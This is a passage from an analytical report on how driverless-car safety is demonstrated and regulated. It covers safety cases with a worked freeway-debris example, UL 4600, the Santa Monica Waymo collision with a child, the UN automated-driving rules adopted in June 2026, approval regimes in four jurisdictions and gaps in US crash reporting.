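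The fix also depends on reaching the cars. The outage affected mobile networks as well as traffic lights, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo says its cars can find a place to pull over without a connection, and Koopman (2026) also insists that they must remain safe during a communications blackout. But hundreds of cars may need a place at once. During the outage, robotaxis blocked one another, so some had to move before others could, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Testing one car with its connection switched off would not reveal this problem. A developer needs to simulate the whole fleet losing contact in a crowded district, and measure how many cars find a safe place and how long emergency routes stay blocked.

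## The safety case, approval rules and monitoring after release

After testing its sensors, simulating hazards such as falling ladders and recording its road miles, a developer must use the results to show that the car is acceptably safe. It does this in a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. In much of the world an authority must accept the safety case before the car goes on sale, but the US federal government does not require this.

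### A safety case for debris on one freeway

A safety case consists of claims, evidence, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims. Suppose a developer claims that its car handles debris acceptably on one named freeway, at up to 65 mph, on dry and wet roads, by day and night. The claim needs a number to define "acceptably". HORIBA MIRA's *MIRA AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023) includes among its hazards both collisions with moving or stationary objects and harm to passengers from hard braking, so the number should cover needless stops as well as missed objects.

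In this invented example, the developer accepts at most one debris-related crash in 60 million miles, roughly the rate that US police record. It splits this limit equally between crashes in which the car fails to detect debris or handles it badly and rear-end crashes after the car brakes for nothing, so each type is limited to one crash in 120 million miles.

If the car meets dangerous debris once in 100,000 miles, it can be allowed to mishandle at most one encounter in 1,200. If one needless hard stop in 1,000 causes a crash, it can be allowed at most one such stop in 120,000 miles. The sensor requirement suggested earlier allowed a needless hard stop every 10,000 miles. Under these assumptions, that would cause a crash every 10 million miles, which is six times the rate allowed for the whole claim. Engineers who write separate requirements for each component can easily overlook this, because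 nobody adds up the risks.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The car uses the freeway only in the stated conditions | Logs of position, weather and speed | A trip through fog that the car did not recognise |
| It responds safely to familiar kinds of debris | Complete approaches on a track, and simulation checked against them | Worn tread from the freeway reflects less light than the tread on the track |
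| It responds safely to unfamiliar kinds | Tests with objects that engineers kept out of the training data | Unfamiliar objects are more common on this freeway than the developer assumed |
| It makes at most one needless hard stop in 120,000 miles | 360,000 miles on the freeway without one | Reviewers find needless stops that the developer had logged as justified |
| Updates do not make any of this worse | Regression tests of the complete software | Engineers tested only the part they had changed |

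Showing that the car mishandles fewer than one encounter in 1,200 takes about 3,600 independent approaches without a failure, or 72 days on a track at 50 a day. Unfamiliar objects need separate evidence. If they make up 4% of encounters, the car can mishandle at most one in 48 of them and stay within the overall limit, even if it never mishandles a familiar object. To show this, the developer would need to test the car with about 144 different withheld objects, and the car would have to handle every one safely.

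Engineers call counter-evidence a defeater. Some defeaters contradict a claim directly, as when the car hits a ladder in clear weather. Others show that correct test results are weak evidence for the claim. For example, a car may pass every test with a piece of tire tread on the track, but if that tread was too reflective, the car could still miss tread on the freeway. A reviewer has to look for both kinds, and the second is harder to find because nothing in the test log looks wrong.

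The developer also has to decide in advance which results after release would make it withdraw the claim. If the car's true rate of needless stops were at the limit, the chance of three or more in 100,000 miles would be only about 5%. Three needless stops in that distance would therefore be a good reason to restrict the car and investigate.

### UL 4600 and the ISO guidance

UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020 with Koopman as lead author, describes what the safety case for a vehicle without a human driver should contain. It lists many topics, including road hazards, sensor faults, maintenance and the people around the car. The developer must address the relevant ones or justify leaving them out, and an independent assessor checks the safety case. The standard does not set a maximum crash rate or a required number of test miles.

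UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether the assumptions in the safety case still hold. One example is the number of needless stops. Another is how often the car meets debris, because the limit of one mishandled encounter in 1,200 is too loose if debris is twice as common as assumed.

A developer can use its results under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, both described earlier, as evidence in a UL 4600 safety case. ISO has also published guidance on demonstrating the safety of complete Level 3 and Level 4 systems. According to BSI's *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems*, the guidance covers design, verification, validation and the period after release, but exempts systems that were already in operation or under development when it was published, which include most of the cars in this report.

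### Three definitions of safe enough

The developer in the example compared its car with the average driver, but there are other ways to define an acceptable risk.

"No unreasonable risk" is the most flexible definition. Under it, a car that rarely crashes can still be judged unsafe if it hits cyclists unusually often, a problem that an average crash rate would hide. But the definition sets no numerical limit, so two reasonable people can examine the same car and disagree about whether it is safe.

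"Better than the average driver" is an easier standard to measure, and Waymo has published strong evidence that its cars meet it for injuries on city streets. But bad drivers raise the average crash rate. If impaired drivers accounted for 5% of all miles and crashed ten times as often per mile as everyone else, a car that matched the average would crash 45% more often than an unimpaired driver.

Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* reports that the UN's new rules combine the absence of unreasonable risk with a requirement that the car drive at least as well as a competent and careful driver. This requirement excludes drunk and distracted drivers from the comparison. Nobody has crash statistics for competent and careful drivers alone, so developers usually compare the car with a model of such a driver in a particular situation.

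### The child in Santa Monica

A collision in Santa Monica, California, shows why it matters what the model driver includes. On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo hit a child within two blocks of an elementary school while parents were dropping off their children. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) records that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. The child ran towards the school from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries.

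Waymo said its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. In Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. An impact at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the kinetic energy of one at 14 mph, so if the model is right, the car's quick reaction may well have prevented a serious injury.

The difference corresponds to a fairly small gain in reaction time. If both drivers brake at 8 m/s², the car needs about 3.2 m to slow from 17 to 6 mph, and the human needs about 1.2 m to slow from 17 to 14 mph. The human therefore starts braking about 2 m later, or about a quarter of a second at 17 mph.

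NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had exercised appropriate caution near the school. This concerns the seconds before the child appeared, when reaction time didn't yet matter. If the car's brakes acted 0.3 seconds after the child came into view, the child was about 5.4 m away when first visible. From 16 mph, the car would have stopped just short of the child. The human driver, who reacts more slowly, would have stopped in time from 13 mph.

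A careful person who had noticed the crossing guard and the double-parked cars might already have been driving at 13 mph. That person would have avoided the collision despite reacting more slowly than the Waymo. Driving at 13 mph instead of 17 adds about four seconds to every 100 m. The calculation depends on the assumed braking, and Waymo's data could change the distances. But the comparison between the two drivers hardly changes whether the delay is 0.2 or 0.5 seconds.

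A model that assumes the human driver is going the same speed as the car compares only their reactions. The Santa Monica results are good evidence that the Waymo reacted better than an attentive person would have, but they don't show that it drove as carefully as a competent one. A useful model of a careful driver must also include the speed that driver would choose before the danger is visible. NHTSA said it would examine how the software is meant to behave around schools at drop-off and pick-up times, including whether it obeys posted speed limits, as well as what the car did after the impact.

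### What the UN adopted in June 2026

On 24 June 2026, WP.29, the UN forum for vehicle rules, adopted two texts on automated driving systems. They have much the same technical content but different legal effects. UN Regulation 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement under which member countries recognise each other's approvals. It covers cars, buses, trucks and some light four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Global Technical Regulation (GTR) 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that also includes countries without such approvals, among them the United States.

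Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by a US law firm, describes the January draft of the GTR. Its main duties are as follows:

- The manufacturer must run a safety management system, meaning the procedures and responsibilities by which it controls risk from development until after release. Internal and external auditors check it periodically.
- It must submit a safety case showing that the system is free from unreasonable risk.
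- It must test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and show that its simulation tools are credible. The authority can demand demonstrations or further tests.
- The car must record safety-related data in a standard format that investigators can retrieve.
- The manufacturer must monitor its cars in service, investigate safety-relevant events and report them to the authorities.

The requirements that cover debris, potholes and animals are broad. The system must detect and respond to objects and events that matter for the driving task. Its driving "shall not cause a collision", and if a collision is unavoidable, it must aim to make it less severe. The manufacturer must describe the operational design domain, including the type and condition of the road, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users. A manufacturer could therefore exclude flooded roads from the domain, but a car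 that can't recognise a flood would still drive into one, so the authority should ask for evidence that the car can detect flooding.

The draft does not specify the smallest object a car must detect, the distance at which it must do so, or a maximum rate of needless braking. Sidley notes that it sets no objective, quantitative performance requirements. The draft is much less specific than UN Regulation 157 for motorway systems, whose formula for cut-ins defines exactly when the car must avoid a crash.

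The rules also leave much of the fallback to the manufacturer. According to draft guidance on GlobalAutoRegs, the rules specify when a car must reach a "mitigated risk condition", normally a standstill with the parking brake on, but not where or how. The car could stop in its lane, stop on the shoulder or leave the highway. Because stopping in a freeway lane can be deadly, the authority has to examine how the safety case describes the car's choice between these options.

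The data recorder could settle some of the disputes in earlier sections. A correction to the draft in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) requires camera images from seven seconds before a triggering event until seven seconds after it. At 65 mph, a car covers about 200 m in seven seconds, so the images would include the point where the car should have detected debris. But like the fleet recordings described earlier, the recorder depends on a trigger. Seven seconds may also have been too short to show the cat KitKat crawling under the stationary Waymo.

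### When the UN rules take effect

The official notice of Regulation 185 from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, opened a six-month period for objections. The regulation would be adopted and enter into force on the same day, around 30 January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the countries in the 1958 agreement object. It will not apply in a country that objects or gives notice that it won't apply the regulation from that date. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* announced that the regulation would enter into force in roughly one month, which is wrong for Regulation 185.

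GTR 26, established by the vote in June, doesn't bind a manufacturer until a country puts it into national law. Under the 1998 agreement, each country is expected to start that process, and must explain in writing if it decides it can't adopt the rule, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). A manufacturer that cites GTR 26 in late 2026 may therefore be describing voluntary compliance.

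Approval authorities will probably start applying the regulation without an agreed guide to interpreting it. WP.29 could adopt the guidance document in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), about two months after the regulation takes effect. Under one draft passage, manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply the idea of a competent and careful driver, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Each manufacturer would then propose the standard for its own car. An authority could still reject a standard that only copies the car's behaviour, such as a model driver who always approaches a school at the same speed as the car.

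A second phase of work, to consider amendments, will run until January 2029. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission has already proposed an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. The plan would apply to events like the San Francisco power outage. The UK has suggested rules for what a car must do when expected remote support doesn't arrive.

### Approval in four jurisdictions

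The next table compares the main systems in late 2026.

| | Before release | Standard of safety | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The manufacturer certifies its own vehicle; some states require permits | No federal standard for how an automated system drives | Crash reports, federal investigations and recalls; states can restrict permits |
| European Union | An authority approves the vehicle type | No unreasonable risk, plus performance requirements and tests | Reports from the manufacturer |
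| United Kingdom | The government authorises the vehicle under a 2024 law that is not yet fully in force | Set with reference to careful and competent human drivers | The government can restrict, suspend or withdraw authorisation |
| China | Approval; a mandatory national standard applies to new types from July 2027 | Detailed national requirements based on the UN draft | All types must comply from July 2028 |

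In the United States, manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards. NHTSA studied how 81 of these standards, many of which assume that somebody sits at the controls, could apply to automated vehicles. No federal standard requires a car to detect a ladder in the road. On 31 July 2026, the agency opened a one-year comment period on new voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases, work zones and remote assistance.

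Federal control therefore begins mostly after release. US law defines a safety defect broadly enough to include software that works as its engineers intended. When a manufacturer decides that a safety defect exists, it must tell NHTSA within five working days and offer a free remedy. NHTSA can also start an investigation, usually with a preliminary evaluation like the one in Santa Monica. It can follow with a more detailed engineering analysis, as it has for Tesla's performance in poor visibility, and eventually order a recall.

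This system has an advantage for rare hazards because the agency can act on a danger that no standard mentions, but somebody usually has to report a dangerous event first. A recall doesn't certify that the repair works, as Waymo's second recall for closed freeway lanes showed.

States decide whether driverless cars may use their roads, and their rules vary widely. California requires a permit from its motor vehicle department to test or deploy them and a separate one from its utilities commission to carry paying passengers. The department took Waymo off the state's freeways in November. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in Congress in February 2026, would replace the state rules with a federal framework.

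The EU approves complete vehicle types. Its regulation combines performance requirements and tests with documents showing that the system is free of unreasonable risks in relevant scenarios. These documents are close to a safety case. A 2026 amendment adds separate specifications for automated valet parking.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company legally responsible for how an authorised car drives. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, with pilot services before then.

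China published GB 44721:2026, its mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 cars, buses and trucks, on 30 July 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. China's representative told a UN meeting in January that the national rules build on the UN draft and add more detailed provisions. Chinese testers may therefore get the fixed limits that the UN left out. More detailed rules make it easier to decide whether a car passes, but they don't guarantee that the tests include the right hazards.

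### What US crash reports leave out

The Standing General Order is the main source of federal data on automated vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), a company must report a crash within five days if somebody dies or goes to hospital, an airbag opens, the car hits a vulnerable road user, or, for automated driving systems, a vehicle needs towing. Less severe crashes of automated systems that damage property go into monthly reports, for which the agency has introduced a $1,000 threshold. NHTSA expects about 5,425 reports a year on automated systems.

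These rules produce several gaps for the hazards in question:

- A car that runs over debris without damage or injury does not generate a report. Nor does one that enters a closed lane, makes another driver brake hard or stops just short of a child.
- The order defines a vulnerable road user as a person, so hitting an animal does not by itself trigger a five-day report.

- The system must have been on at some point in the 30 seconds before the crash. The order applies only to named companies, of which there were 106 in March 2026.
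- The reports include neither the total miles driven nor the number of hazards met.

The order also requires fewer reports for Level 2 systems, such as Tesla's supervised FSD, than for Waymo's cars. If a supervised Tesla hits a deer and needs a tow truck, but no airbag deploys and nobody goes to hospital, Tesla doesn't have to report the crash. Waymo would have to report the same crash within five days. A count of deer or debris collisions from these data would therefore favour Tesla even if both cars drove equally well.

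Near-miss measurements could fill part of the gap. In research that the European Commission presented in October 2026, analysts calculated safety indicators for 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes of human drivers. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. A score of 0.883 means that a randomly chosen crash looks more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time.

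Such indicators are useful for following trends across a fleet, but like other near-miss counts they miss any hazard that the car never detects.

### The dispute over safety cases

Supporters of safety cases argue that no list of tests can cover everything a car might meet on an open road. If regulators required cars to stop for a standard box, developers would make their cars stop for that box, but the list would still omit a ladder hanging from a truck or a deer that turns back. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) found a similar gap in a draft of the EU rules, objecting that the tests focused on other vehicles and covered pedestrians and cyclists in cities too little.

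Manufacturers can also adapt a safety case to the car. A camera-only car and one with lidar need different evidence, and a fixed test might suit only one of them. AAMVA (2026), which represents the officials who license drivers and register vehicles in North America, supports the UN draft's preference for performance-based requirements over prescriptive ones. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative at WP.29 described the UN rules as relying more on management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass or fail criteria.

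Critics object that a developer writes the argument, chooses the evidence and often sets the limit that its own car must meet. A company with thousands of pages of results can leave out the few that matter without stating anything false. The examiner may lack the data or the staff to notice. This affects other countries too, because under the 1958 agreement they are expected to recognise an approval even from the most lenient authority.

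UN experts have found it hard to match the requirements of the new Regulation 185 with ways to assess them. A British paper from September 2026 identifies requirements that have no specific assessment provision, and assessment provisions with no corresponding requirement. Japan has raised similar concerns about end-to-end networks, whose decisions are hard to reproduce or trace after an accident. A safety case for such a network may rest almost entirely on test results. The FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, called the UN rules a beginning and not a definitive validation of the technology.

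Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) describe two ways to make such rules more concrete. A regulator can give manufacturers metrics and checklists, or it can define "safety" and "risk" more precisely. With better definitions, a developer couldn't change the meaning of "acceptable" halfway through its argument. But an examiner still couldn't use them to decide whether one mishandled encounter in 1,200 is good enough, so regulators will need some numbers as well.

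A short fixed test can't replace a safety case, though critics are right that a safety case without limits is too easy to pass. Suppose an authority chooses 60 debris tests and keeps them secret until the day. A car that handles 95% of such cases would have less than a 5% chance of passing all of them, while one that handles 99.9% would have a 94% chance. The test would therefore expose a badly exaggerated claim in a day or two. But it couldn't reliably distinguish a car that fails once in 1,200 encounters from one that fails once in 200, because the worse car would still pass about three times in four. To tell them apart, the authority has to rely on the developer's results from thousands of approaches to debris, and it should be able to inspect every failed run and the reason for every excluded one.
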